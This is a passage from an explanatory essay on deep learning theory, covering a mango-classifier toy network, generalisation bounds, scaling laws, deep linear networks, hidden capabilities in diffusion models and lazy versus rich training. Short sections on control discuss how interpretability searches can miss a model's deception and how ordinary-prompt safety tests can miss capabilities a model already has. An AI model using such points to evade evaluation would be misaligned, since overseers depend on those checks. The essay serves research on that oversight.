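# How neural networks learn concepts: the state of the theory, and whether it can help control AI

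## What a network learns, and what a theory would have to explain

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings, which a training procedure chooses by working through examples. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are neural networks with billions of these settings. During training, neural networks come to compute internal quantities that match concepts a person can name, such as the language of a text or the presence of a plant in a photograph, although no programmer wrote a rule for them. Researchers can often find these concepts in a trained network, but they have no general theory for predicting which concepts a training run will produce, when each will appear, or in what form. This gap limits how far anyone can predict or control the behaviour of AI systems.

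### A network that judges mangoes

A small example from *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026), a philosophical paper on learning theory, shows the parts of a learning problem. A shopper wants to use two numbers to tell whether a mango is good: its colour, from 0 (dark green) to 1 (dark brown), and its softness, from 0 (rock hard) to 1 (mushy). The shopper has already tasted some mangoes, so each of these has a label, 1 for good and 0 for bad.

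A network for this job could have two inputs, two intermediate units and one output. Each unit multiplies the inputs by weights, adds a constant, and passes on the result if it is positive and zero if it is not. The output is a weighted sum of the two units plus another constant. That makes nine adjustable numbers, which are the network's *parameters* (many writers loosely call them all weights). Suppose training has left them at values for which

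unit A = max(0, colour + softness − 0.6)

unit B = max(0, colour + softness − 1.2)

score = 2 × A − 5 × B

and the shopper buys when the score is above 0.5. A mango with colour 0.5 and softness 0.6 gives A = 0.5 and B = 0, so it scores 1 and the shopper buys it. A mango with colour 0.8 and softness 0.9 gives A = 1.1 and B = 0.5, scores −0.3, and stays on the stall. The values of A and B are *activations*, the numbers that the network computes for one particular input. They change from mango to mango, while the parameters stay put once training is over.

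Training starts with random parameters and improves them by *gradient descent*. Suppose the weight on A were still 1 instead of 2. The first mango would then score 0.5 against a label of 1, a squared error of 0.25. The slope of that error with respect to the weight, found by calculus, is −0.5, so a larger weight would lower the error. Gradient descent multiplies the slope by a small number called the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight rises to 1.05 and the error on this mango falls to about 0.226. Training repeats this step many times across the whole sample, adjusting all nine parameters at once. Language models learn in essentially the same way, with billions of parameters and the next word of a text as the label.

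Unit A rises as a mango ripens and unit B activates only when the fruit is overripe, although nobody programmed ripeness into the network. A *feature* is a property of the input that a network computes and uses internally. A *concept* is a feature, or a group of features, that matches something a person can name. Other features would work equally well here. If we replace A with a unit A′ = max(0, 1.2 − colour − softness) and make the score 1.2 − 2 × A′ − 3 × B, the new network reaches the same verdict as the first on every possible mango, but A′ measures how *unripe* the fruit is. So we cannot tell from behaviour alone which concepts a network uses, even when it has only two units and nine parameters.

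### Complexity, not secrecy

One might expect the answer to follow from the training set-up, since that set-up is completely explicit. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list four ingredients: the architecture (which units exist and how they connect), the data, the task (an error measure L to make small), and the learning rule. In its simplest form the learning rule is one line,

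new parameters = old parameters − η × (gradient of L),

where η is the learning rate. An experimenter can also record every parameter, activation and gradient at every step. Brain scientists have nothing comparable. Companies do keep the data and parameters of their leading models private, but their own staff, who can look at all of it, still cannot derive what a training run will produce.

On this account, the obstacle is complexity. In the mango network, the right change to the weight on A depends on A's current value, which depends on the weights feeding into A. Those weights are changing at the same time, and all of this depends on which mangoes are in the sample. A large model has billions of such equations, all affecting one another, and is trained on a body of text or images that nobody knows how to summarise. Kunin compared training a network with civil engineering in an interview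 with Imbue, an AI company that helps to fund the research. An engineer designs the bridge itself and can calculate how each choice affects whether it stands, whereas someone who trains a network designs only the conditions under which the network takes shape.

### Why the classical theory fell short

Learning theory is much older than today's networks, and it worked for simpler methods. Its main question was when a rule that fits the examples will also succeed on new cases. The shopper can measure a rule's error on mangoes already tasted, but cares about its error on all the mangoes the market might ever offer. The difference between these two errors is the *generalisation gap*.

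The classical bound on this gap depends on the whole class of rules the learner may choose from. Suppose the shopper considers only straight lines across the colour–softness square, with good mangoes on one side and bad ones on the other. Lines can sort three mangoes in every possible way, provided the three do not lie in a row, but they cannot do this for any set of four. If a line nevertheless fits a hundred mangoes well, it has probably found a real pattern. Vapnik and Chervonenkis made this precise in a theorem published in 1971. The flexibility of a class is called its *capacity*. If the capacity is finite, then for any margin ε and any small probability δ there is a sample size beyond which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error on the sample lies within ε of the true error for every rule in the class at once. The theorem assumes that old and new mangoes are independent draws from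 the same source. The guarantee is tighter for classes with less capacity, which is a reason to prefer simple classes.

A network's capacity grows with its number of parameters, and modern networks have so many that the guarantee allows any error rate. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether the capacity that matters in practice could be much smaller, because gradient descent might reach only a limited subset of the possible rules. They took CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and replaced the true training labels with random ones, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck". A network with about 1.65 million parameters fitted the random labels perfectly, but scored 9.78 percent on new pictures, no better than guessing. Trained on the true labels, without any of the usual methods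 for preventing overfitting, the same network also fitted its training set perfectly, and scored 85.75 percent on new pictures. On ImageNet, a far larger collection with 1,000 categories, a network reached 95.20 percent accuracy on about a million random labels, although Zhang and colleagues had not retuned its training settings.

The two CIFAR-10 runs differ only in their labels, so any guarantee that depends only on the architecture, the sample size and the training method has to cover both. Since the gap in the random run is about 90 points, no such guarantee can explain why the gap in the other is only 14. The usual penalties on large weights don't explain it either. They improved accuracy on new pictures somewhat, but networks generalised fairly well without them, and several could still fit random labels when the penalties were applied.

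The experiment does not rule out that networks can generalise, or that some bound could work. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an overview of deep learning theory, points out that an informative bound has to use further information, such as the data or the particular solution that training found. One family of results, PAC-Bayes bounds, compares the trained network with a reference distribution over parameters, and the bound becomes looser as the distance between them grows. This approach has produced meaningful guarantees for networks that recognise handwritten digits, which are far smaller than language models.

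A more popular answer is that, among the many parameter settings that fit the data perfectly, gradient descent tends to find simple ones. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the proof behind the classical theory doesn't cover this answer. The classical theorem is about simple *classes* of rules, while the new accounts are about individual solutions that are simple in having, say, small weights or a short description. No theorem connects those properties to success on new data. The objection seems right, but networks may still have a bias towards simple solutions, and someone may one day explain why it helps. Simon and colleagues themselves list whether a general bias towards simplicity exists as an open problem.

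Better bounds on the error would still not show which concept a network has learned. The two mango networks agree on every mango, so they have exactly the same true error, and a theory of error rates cannot be used to distinguish ripeness from unripeness.

### What scaling laws predict

A language model's *loss* measures how poorly it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word), averaged over a large amount of text. Engineers found that, within one family of models, the loss falls along a smooth curve as the number of parameters, the amount of data or the computing power grows. No theorem had given them reason to expect this. The curve is a power law, meaning that the part of the loss that training can still remove shrinks in proportion to 1/P^α, where P might be the number of training tokens and α is the *exponent*. Companies fit these *scaling laws* to cheaper training runs and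 use them to plan expensive ones.

The exponent greatly affects how much data a network needs. Halving the removable loss takes eight times as much data at α = 1/3 and about 42 times as much at α = 0.185. According to Simon and colleagues, no framework can robustly predict α across realistic settings before it is measured, although recent work has made a start.

The recent work they have in mind is by Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, who treat the case in which only the amount of text limits the model. Two facts about the text enter the derivation. As a reader sees more preceding tokens, uncertainty about the next one falls towards a floor, and with n tokens of context the distance to the floor shrinks as n^−γ. The correlation between tokens that stand n places apart also weakens, as n^−β. Now a sample of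 P tokens contains random noise of order P^−1/2, so a model can detect correlations only out to the distance at which they sink into that noise. Setting n^−β equal to P^−1/2 gives a usable context of about P^(1/(2β)) tokens. If the model quickly learns to exploit all the context within that range, its remaining removable loss is that length raised to the power −γ, and hence

α = γ / (2β).

The formula gives 0.185 for TinyStories, a collection of machine-written children's stories, and 0.141 for a set of Wikipedia articles. The loss curves of small language models agreed with both values within the error margins over most of the range tested.

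This is a real advance, with two qualifications. First, the usable context in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens, and nobody has checked the formula on the trillions of tokens used to train a commercial model. Second, Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of models they had already trained, because there are too many possible contexts to obtain it by counting. The value hardly varied between architectures, which supports their interpretation of γ as a property of the text, but nobody can yet make the prediction without training models first.

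*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) offers a rival view, in which the data barely affect the exponent. It argues that α is one-third for training time, and in effect for data, because of softmax, the function language models use to turn scores into probabilities, and that the text changes only the multiplier in front of the power law. Liu and Gore point to the Chinchilla family of models, for which two analyses of the same data found exponents of 0.28 and 0.37, but they present their view as a hypothesis that needs more verification. Whether the data affect the exponent is not settled, though both theories may be right in their own settings. Liu and Gore have in mind huge runs that see each token about once, whereas the other theory concerns models that have exhausted a small corpus.

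Even if the exponents were settled, the loss would still be an average over everything the model reads, and particular abilities do not follow from it in any simple way. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) lists tasks on which performance gets worse as loss improves, goes up and down, or shows no trend. Some abilities appear suddenly at a certain scale, with no sign of them in smaller models, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction of performance on particular tasks as an unsolved challenge. However, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with equal loss have similar abilities, even across architectures, as long as the mix of training data is the same. Each mix of data therefore has its own curve from loss to ability, which researchers have to measure. An ability is also not the same as a concept, since two models might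 translate French equally well by different internal means, just as two networks can agree about mangoes.

### The proposal for a learning mechanics

Simon, Kunin and twelve co-authors claim that a theory to fill this gap is already emerging. It would describe the important statistics of training, internal representations, final parameters and performance. It would aim to predict typical behaviour accurately, whereas classical theory sought guarantees for the worst case. They propose to call it *learning mechanics* because it would study how gradients move parameters, much as mechanics studies how forces move bodies.

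They offer five lines of evidence. Theorists can solve the training equations of some simplified networks exactly. Letting some quantity, such as the number of units in each layer, grow without limit often yields simpler equations that still describe real networks. Certain large-scale measurements follow simple formulas, the best known being the scaling laws. Theorists have begun to separate the effects of the *hyperparameters*, the settings such as learning rate and layer width that engineers choose by hand, so trial and error is no longer the only way to set them. Finally, networks with different architectures, data and tasks often develop similar behaviour and internal representations, which suggests a common cause, although how similar they look depends on the measure used.

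Advocates chose these five approaches, and Kunin described them to Imbue as the most promising ones, not a full review. The third and fourth have less to do with concepts, since they are mostly about error and how training is conducted. The other three come closer to describing what a network represents, but often in settings much simpler than a language model.

Simon and colleagues distinguish a physics, a biology and a psychology of deep learning. For the mango network, the physics would predict how the nine parameters change during training. The biology would examine the inside of the trained network and find that unit B responds to overripe fruit. The attempt to do this for large networks is called *mechanistic interpretability*. The psychology would study which mangoes the network recommends, and for a language model it would include capabilities, personality and goals. Simon and colleagues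 concede that the physics alone is too low-level to answer questions about meaning. Interpretability addresses those questions but lacks mathematical foundations, and researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of its basic unit, the feature. Whether the physics can supply that definition is one of the paper's ten open problems, and much of the hope that theory will help with safety depends on the answer.

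### Four kinds of control

"Control" could mean several things here, and a theory might deliver one without the others.

*Prediction before training* would mean using the tasted mangoes, the architecture and the learning rule to predict whether unit A or unit A′ will form. An engineer who could do this for a language model could change the data before the model learned an unwanted concept.

*Detection* means reading a concept from a trained network's activations. A shopper can spot overripe fruit by watching unit B. The shopper doesn't need to know how B arose, but does need to know what it measures. Someone who had learned to read unit A as ripeness would read it backwards in the second network.

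*Intervention* means changing behaviour by acting on the concept. Forcing B to zero raises the overripe mango's score from −0.3 to 2.2, so the shopper now buys it. An intervention can work on the cases someone tries and still have side effects on others.

*Assurance* that a behaviour is absent is the most demanding, because it concerns every input, including untested ones. For the mango network it is easy to obtain. The score depends only on colour plus softness and falls in a straight line once that sum passes 1.2, so three lines of algebra show that the network rejects every mango whose sum exceeds about 1.43. Nobody has a comparable argument for a large language model. Searching its activations and finding no sign of deception is not enough, because the model may hold the concept in a form that the search was not built to find.

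## Deep linear networks: concepts learned in order of strength

Each unit in the mango network outputs zero when its sum is negative. Without that rule, the network would be *linear*. Its score could only rise or only fall as a mango ripened, so it could not reject both hard and mushy mangoes. A *deep linear network* stacks two or more linear layers. Since the layers multiply out to a single matrix, the extra layers add nothing to what the network can compute. But they change how it learns, and theorists can solve the training equations on paper. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found the solution that a lot of later work builds on.

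### From two matrices to one equation

In an example adapted from *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018), a network receives the name of a living thing (canary, salmon, oak or rose) and has to output its properties. All four grow, the two animals move, and the two plants have roots. The canary also flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. The network has four inputs, one for each name, and seven outputs, one for each property. A matrix W₁ turns the input x into hidden activations, and a matrix W₂ turns these into the prediction W₂W₁x.

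With a very small learning rate, gradient descent on the squared error becomes a smooth motion:

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σ − W₂W₁)

τ dW₂/dt = (Σ − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ

Here Σ holds the correlations between inputs and correct outputs, which in this example is the table of ones and zeros listing which item has which property. The constant τ sets the time scale, which is longer when the learning rate is lower. The equations assume *whitened* inputs, which are uncorrelated with one another and equally variable. That holds here because each name has its own input and all names appear equally often.

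Each matrix's rate of change depends on the other matrix, which makes the equations hard to solve as they stand. Two steps separate them. The first is the singular value decomposition, a standard way of writing any table as a sum of simple patterns, or *modes*:

Σ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each mode, v gives a weight to every item, u gives a weight to every property, and the singular value s measures how much of the table the mode accounts for. The strongest mode in the example gives all four items the same weight and has strength √7, or about 2.65. The next one, with strength √3 (about 1.73), separates animals from plants. Two more, of strength 1 each, separate bird from fish and tree from flower.

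The second step is an assumption about the starting weights. Suppose they are small and *aligned* with the modes, so that each mode has a private channel through the hidden layer, with one weight p leading in and one weight q leading out. The modes then evolve independently, and each obeys

τ dp/dt = q(s − pq)  and  τ dq/dt = p(s − pq).

The product a = pq is the strength that the mode has reached in the network so far. If p and q start out equal they stay equal, and the product rule of calculus gives

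τ da/dt = (p² + q²)(s − a) = 2a(s − a).

The factor (s − a) is the error that remains in this mode. The factor a comes from depth: the gradient for p contains q and the gradient for q contains p, so while both weights are tiny, neither changes much. Growth is slow at first, then speeds itself up, and finally levels off as a approaches s. The solution is an S-shaped curve,

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀),

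where a₀ is the starting value. It reaches half its final height at t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1).

Suppose every mode starts at 0.001. A mode of strength 4 reaches half its final value at about 1.04τ, and a mode of strength 1 at about 3.45τ. When the stronger mode passes 90 percent of its final value, the weaker one is still at 1.4 percent. Smaller starting weights widen the gap between the halfway times. If the modes start at one millionth instead, those times are 1.90τ and 6.91τ, but each mode takes no longer than before to climb from 10 to 90 percent. The loss therefore falls in sudden drops separated by long flat stretches.

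With one weight matrix instead of two, the factor a disappears from the equation, and every mode gets halfway to its final value at about 0.69τ, however strong it is. On whitened data, the order of learning therefore comes entirely from depth.

The formula assumes that the initial weights are aligned, which isn't how real networks start. Saxe and colleagues therefore compared it with simulated networks that started from small random weights and learned 32 items with 1,000 properties each. The formula was a reasonable approximation for both linear networks and networks with a nonlinear (tanh) hidden layer, though they warn that the agreement with nonlinear networks probably depends on the task.

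### Plants and animals before birds and fish

In the living-things example, with the same starting value of 0.001, the halfway times are 1.49τ for what all four items share, 2.15τ for animal versus plant, and 3.45τ for the two fine distinctions. If each mode finished before the next began, the network's output for "salmon" would go through these stages:

| Latest mode learned | grows | moves | has roots | flies | swims |
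|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| what all four share | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| animal versus plant | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| bird versus fish | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the stages were fully separate, the salmon's score for "flies" would climb to 0.5 and then return to zero, although no training example paired a salmon with flying. The stages overlap a little, so the score peaks at about 0.38. It rises because the network separates animals from plants before it separates birds from fish, and in between it gives the salmon a share of the canary's properties. Saxe and colleagues call this an illusory correlation and compare it with young children's claims that worms have bones. They prove that a network with a single weight matrix never produces one. Someone monitoring training may therefore see a particular error grow for a while because the network is making progress elsewhere.

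To move beyond toy tables, they generated data by passing properties down an evolutionary tree, with a small chance of change along each branch. The modes of such data correspond to the branches of the tree, and broader divisions have larger singular values. A deep linear network therefore separates animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual species, each in a fairly sudden step. Researchers had already seen this sequence in simulations of a nonlinear network but could not explain it.

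The network learns animal versus plant first because that distinction accounts for more of the data, but a broad distinction doesn't always do so. Saxe and colleagues construct data in which categories at a middle level, such as "bird", differ so sharply from one another that they become the strongest and are learned first. *Diffusion models*, which generate images or text by learning to turn noise into realistic samples, follow something like the reverse order. *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* (2025) reports that, with limited training, these models produce samples that are coherent locally but not globally, and that the coherent stretches grow longer as training continues. The paper predicted this from a simple artificial grammar and confirmed it on web text and ImageNet. So we can't assume that broad distinctions come first, and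 predicting the order requires measuring the data.

The theory also predicts which distinctions a network will never learn. A hidden layer with only k units ends up with the k strongest modes and nothing else. With two hidden units, the living-things network would stop at the second row of the table, and the salmon's score for flying would stay at 0.5. Noise imposes another limit. Suppose a category consists of K₁ items that tend to share K₂ properties, within a data set of N₁ items and N₂ properties. Saxe and colleagues define its coherence as

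C = SNR × K₁K₂ / √(N₁N₂),

where the signal-to-noise ratio SNR measures how much more often the shared properties occur inside the category than outside it. If C is 1 or less, the network doesn't learn the category at all. Among 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, with an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties has a coherence of 1.26 and the network can learn it. One of 35 items and 35 properties comes to 0.97 and is lost in the noise. This is prediction before training in the full sense, for a very simple kind of concept.

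Even in deep linear networks, the equations determine the hidden layer's representation of the items only up to an arbitrary rotation. We can therefore calculate how far apart the items lie, but not which hidden unit will respond to birds.

### Saddle to saddle

The loss has flat stretches because training passes near *saddle points*, which are settings of the parameters where the gradient is zero but the error could still fall in some direction, as at the top of a mountain pass. In a deep linear network, all-zero weights form a saddle point, and so does every state in which the network has learned its strongest modes perfectly and the others not at all. Training from small weights moves from the neighbourhood of one saddle point to the next. It slows near each one because the gradient there is almost zero, and speeds up once the next mode has grown large enough to reduce the error noticeably.

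In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) argue that the same account applies well beyond linear networks. They use the word "unit" for a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small filter that slides across an image) or an attention head (a component that lets a language model combine information from different words). Suppose a network with three units has settled at a point where its gradient is zero. They prove that a network with four units can reproduce the same behaviour, for instance by leaving the extra unit at zero, and that its gradient is zero there too. For the larger network, this point is usually a saddle. They also prove that there are paths on which a wide network behaves exactly like a narrower one throughout training. If training stays near these paths, the network first solves the task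 as well as one unit can, then as well as two can, and so on. A simple solution is then one that needs few units, so what counts as simple depends on the architecture. For networks of ReLU units, like those in the mango network, it is a function with few bends.

In deep linear networks, the singular values of the data separate the learning stages in time. In a simplified form of attention, the random starting weights separate them, because a unit that happens to start slightly larger grows faster than the rest. The data alone are then not enough to predict when each stage will happen.

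The proofs about saddles and paths are general, but Zhang, Saxe and Latham give only heuristic arguments, for two-layer networks, that training follows those paths. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* analyses how deep nonlinear networks leave the first saddle and suggests, without proving, that later saddles follow. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), a proof that covers all of training in deeper networks is still an open problem. Learning in stages also depends on small starting weights. With large ones, the same architectures can learn smoothly.

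### Setting the order in an image generator

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small diffusion models to draw coloured circles from instructions. The training images showed large red, large blue and small red circles, 2,048 of each. The researchers tested whether the models could draw a small blue circle, a combination absent from training, and used a separate classifier to identify the colour and size of each result.

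They define the *concept signal* of a property as how much the image changes when the property changes. They generated the images themselves, so they could control this signal. Moving the two colours closer together in shade weakened the colour signal, and making the circles more similar in size weakened the size signal. They then counted the training steps needed to reach 80 percent accuracy on the unseen combination. Networks learned a concept faster when its signal was stronger, so the concept with the stronger signal came first. If size had the stronger signal, the network at first drew a small red circle when asked for a small blue one, and got the colour right later.

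The match with singular values is suggestive, but a diffusion model is not a deep linear network. Yang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, supplied a bridge. They reduced the drawing task to one of copying points in space. Each concept has its own axis, and the training points form a cluster on each of the s axes, at distance μ from the origin and with spread σ. The test point combines all the concepts. For a network with one weight matrix, the solution approaches the correct value on each axis at a rate of

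σ² + μ²/s.

These inputs are not whitened, so the order of learning here does not require depth. It depends on both the strength of the signal and the diversity of the examples. With two concepts at distances 1 and 2 and a small spread, the rates are about 0.5 and 2, so the network learns the more distant concept first. If the spread along the axis of the weaker concept, at distance 1, is above about 1.23, the network learns that concept faster instead.

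The most informative result came from dropping the assumption of aligned weights. In a two-layer network with a more general starting point, the weights that link one concept to another at first grow along with the correct ones. If their signs happen to help, the output for the unseen combination moves towards the right answer. As the strongest concept nears full strength, it suppresses these cross-links, and the output swings back towards a familiar training example before turning to the right answer again. The test error falls, rises and then falls again. Yang and colleagues derived this detour for the copying task and then found it in a diffusion model that drew circles. This is a good test of the theory, because a simple rule of "stronger first" would not have suggested the detour. The same equations also allow the cross-links to suppress a weak concept so thoroughly that the network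 never learns to use it in new combinations. The separate equations for aligned modes cannot represent this failure.

### Capabilities that ordinary prompts miss

Park and colleagues noticed that a network, on its way to the small blue circle, would often drift towards a familiar training example and then abruptly change direction, while still drawing the wrong picture. They suspected that by this point the network had already learned to vary colour and size separately, and that only the link from the instruction to this ability was missing.

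To check, they saved copies of the network during training and prompted each copy for a small blue circle in three ways. The first used the ordinary instruction. The second exaggerated the colour in the instruction, changing the red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). The third kept the ordinary instruction but added a component for "blue" to the network's internal encoding of it. With the first method, some of the five runs reached nearly 100 percent accuracy after about 8,000 steps, and others never succeeded. With either other method, all five runs succeeded from about 6,000 steps, which is also when the sharp turn occurred.

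The same adjustments failed at earlier stages of training and began to work at nearly the same step in every run, which is evidence against the objection that adding "blue" supplies the answer instead of revealing an ability. Park and colleagues also put the component that encodes instructions in a fully trained network into copies from earlier in training. Ordinary instructions then began to work at about the same early point. So the later part of training seems mainly to connect the instruction to an ability the network already has.

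Missing labels widened the gap. In an experiment with red and blue circles and triangles, the researchers deleted the word "red" from some of the captions for red triangles. The more captions they changed, the more slowly the model learned. When asked for blue triangles, it drew purple ones and eventually red ones, as though it had learned that being red was part of being a triangle. With half of the captions changed, the ordinary instruction still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps, while the exaggerated one worked in all five after about 1,000.

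On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, a network trained on combinations of gender and smiling showed the same sharp turn. For gender and hats, ordinary instructions never produced a woman in a hat within two million training steps, but internal adjustments began to do so at around 500,000. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) provides similar evidence. It describes a method for recovering unseen combinations from already trained diffusion models, provided the individual elements appeared in the training data.

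Park and colleagues hypothesize that generative models in general acquire hidden capabilities suddenly and consistently, before ordinary prompts reveal them. Their evidence comes from small networks and mostly from artificial images with two or three independent concepts, and they acknowledge that real concepts are often hierarchical or relational. The experiments show that the gap between acquiring a capability and displaying it under ordinary prompts can be wide, but they don't show how common this gap is in large models.

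### Where the assumptions fail

The most obvious false assumption is that the network is linear. A linear network can't represent "one or the other but not both", and the strength of such a concept is not enough to predict when a network will learn it. *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* proposes a measure called the leap, which is roughly the number of new input variables a network must discover together before its error falls. Leaving aside smaller factors, the conjectured training time for d inputs grows as d² when the leap is 2 or less and as d³ when it is 3. With 1,000 inputs, d² is a million and d³ is a billion. The paper proves a version of this conjecture for two-layer networks and one class of functions.

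In the linear theory, each mode also has its own error to correct, so the network eventually learns weak modes if it has enough capacity. Real classifiers may never learn their weaker features. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) trained networks on data in which a simple feature and several complex ones were each enough to give the right answer. The networks still performed perfectly when the complex features were scrambled, but did no better than chance when the simple one was. Once they had learned to remove the error using the simple feature, they had no error left to make them learn the others.

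The order also depends on the learning rule. Muon, a recent alternative to plain gradient descent, builds on a method that gives every direction in the gradient equal weight. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports that in deep linear networks this idealised method avoids the saddles and learns all the modes at once, so the predicted order disappears. But that analysis assumes that every step uses the whole data set, whereas in practice each step uses a small random batch, which makes the gradient noisy. *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) finds that this noise restores learning one feature at a time, because when the gradient is small compared with the noise, the average update becomes roughly proportional to the gradient, as in plain gradient descent. Changing only the optimiser or the batch size could therefore change the order in which a network learns.

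Large networks do learn in some kind of order. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models develop during training, collects evidence that networks learn averages before correlations and correlations before subtler statistics, and that language models form a component early in training that predicts a word from the one before it. It also cautions that networks may learn the most frequent patterns first, and that the patterns people describe as simple may happen to be common. Simplicity and frequency would produce the same order on ordinary data, but they would lead to different predictions for unusual data.

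### What this offers control

For controlling a network, the theory is most useful as a guide to changing the training data. In the image experiments, stronger contrast made a concept appear sooner, and missing labels delayed it or fused it with another concept. In the copying task, more varied examples had a similar effect to stronger contrast. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) pursues a related idea for language models, using the training data to weaken the preference for easy features. But Park and colleagues could measure concept signals because they built the images from a known list of concepts. No such list exists for internet text, so nobody can yet calculate how strong the signal for "deception" is in a training set and predict when a model will learn it.

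The hidden capabilities affect how much trust a safety test deserves. Suppose drawing small blue circles were dangerous, and a developer planned to stop training before a network could do it. A developer who tested only with ordinary prompts would have seen no reason to stop in the runs where those prompts kept failing, even though slightly exaggerating the colour was enough to produce the circles. Even in the runs where ordinary prompts eventually worked, tests that adjust the model's internal activations would have caught the problem thousands of steps earlier, but only because the tester already knew that "blue" was the concept to strengthen.

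## Very wide networks: when features are learned, and how settings carry over from small models to large

Theorists can solve a deep linear network because its units are linear. They can also make training easier to analyze by keeping the units nonlinear and letting the number in each layer, the *width*, grow without limit. Simon and colleagues compare this to the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many molecules. The law describes real samples of gas well because the motions of single molecules average out. In a very wide network, theorists can likewise follow the units as a population, without tracking each one.

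As a network widens, a sum over its units would grow without limit unless each unit's contribution shrank. How fast the contributions shrink determines whether the network learns any features.

### The lazy limit

Take a network with one hidden layer of n units,

f(x) = (1/√n) × Σ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x),

where wᵢ holds the weights into unit i, aᵢ is the weight out of it, φ is the nonlinearity, and all the weights start as random numbers of ordinary size. A sum of n random terms has a size of about √n, because the terms partly cancel, so the factor 1/√n keeps the starting output moderate.

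With 10,000 units, the factor is 0.01. To raise the output by 1, each unit only has to raise its term by 0.01, since 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. With a million units, 0.001 is enough. The wider the network, the less each unit has to change to produce the change in output that the task requires.

When parameters move so little, a straight-line approximation describes the network well. Write θ for all the parameters, θ₀ for their starting values, and ∇f(x) for the slopes of the output with respect to the parameters at the start. The *linearised network* is

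f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + ∇f(x)·(θ − θ₀).

It is linear in its parameters but not in its input, the reverse of a deep linear network. If the loss is half the squared error, gradient descent with small steps moves the parameters at the rate −Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ) ∇f(xⱼ), where the sum runs over the training examples. Multiplying by ∇f(x) gives the change in the prediction for any input x:

df(x)/dt = −Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ) (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ),  where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′).

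K is the *neural tangent kernel*. It measures how far a correction on one input carries over to another. If the network scores one mango too low, training raises the scores of other mangoes in proportion to their similarity under K. For the network above,

K(x, x′) = (1/n) Σ [φ(wᵢ·x) φ(wᵢ·x′) + aᵢ² φ′(wᵢ·x) φ′(wᵢ·x′) x·x′],

which is an average over the units. As n grows, this average settles at the same value for almost any random start. It also stays there during training, because no unit moves enough to alter it. Jacot and colleagues proved this in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), and *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) reaches the same conclusion by estimating sizes, much as here.

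The network has become a *kernel method*, a learner that compares inputs by a fixed measure of similarity. Its training equation is easy to solve because the error splits into independent patterns. Each pattern shrinks as e^(−λt), where λ is its strength in the kernel. The order in which the network learns these patterns therefore depends on the architecture and the inputs, but not on the labels. In a deep linear network, the labels also affect the order because they help determine the singular values.

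According to Simon and colleagues, this theory accurately predicts how well a linearised network will do on new data. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning, further training that adapts a language model to a task, takes place close to this regime. But a network in this limit learns no features. Researchers disagree about how to define feature learning, but they agree that the hidden activations for a given input must at least change. In this limit, the activations keep their random starting values. Chizat and colleagues named this kind of training *lazy*.

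### The rich limit

If the scaling factor is 1/n instead of 1/√n, it equals 0.0001 for a network with 10,000 units. Raising the output by 1 then requires each unit to shift its term by about 1, which is about as large as the term was at the start, so the hidden activations have to change. The slopes are also smaller, so the learning rate must grow in proportion to n to keep training from stalling. The kernel is still an average over units, but the units now change during training, so the network's measure of similarity adapts to the task. Theorists call this the *rich* regime.

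Greg Yang and Edward Hu proved in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) that, within a broad family of scaling rules, every rule with a stable and non-trivial infinite-width limit leads either to feature learning or to a fixed kernel, never both. They also computed the feature-learning limit for two tasks, learning word vectors and recognising characters from a few examples. On both tasks, it outperformed the kernel limits and finite-width networks.

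Networks of ordinary size show the same contrast. Chizat and colleagues demonstrated it in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018), and Simon and colleagues reproduced the experiment. A "teacher" network with three ReLU units labels points in a plane, and a "student" with 200 units learns from those labels. The student's output is

f(x) = (α/200) × Σ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x),

and only the multiplier α differs between the two runs. With α = 0.1, the student's weights grow considerably and gather around the directions of the teacher's three units, so the student has found the teacher's features. With α = 30, the loss also falls, but the weights hardly move, because a large multiplier turns tiny changes into large effects on the output. One number, which does not alter what the network can compute, decides whether the student finds the teacher's features. Someone who saw only a falling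 loss could not tell which had happened.

### One hidden direction among a hundred

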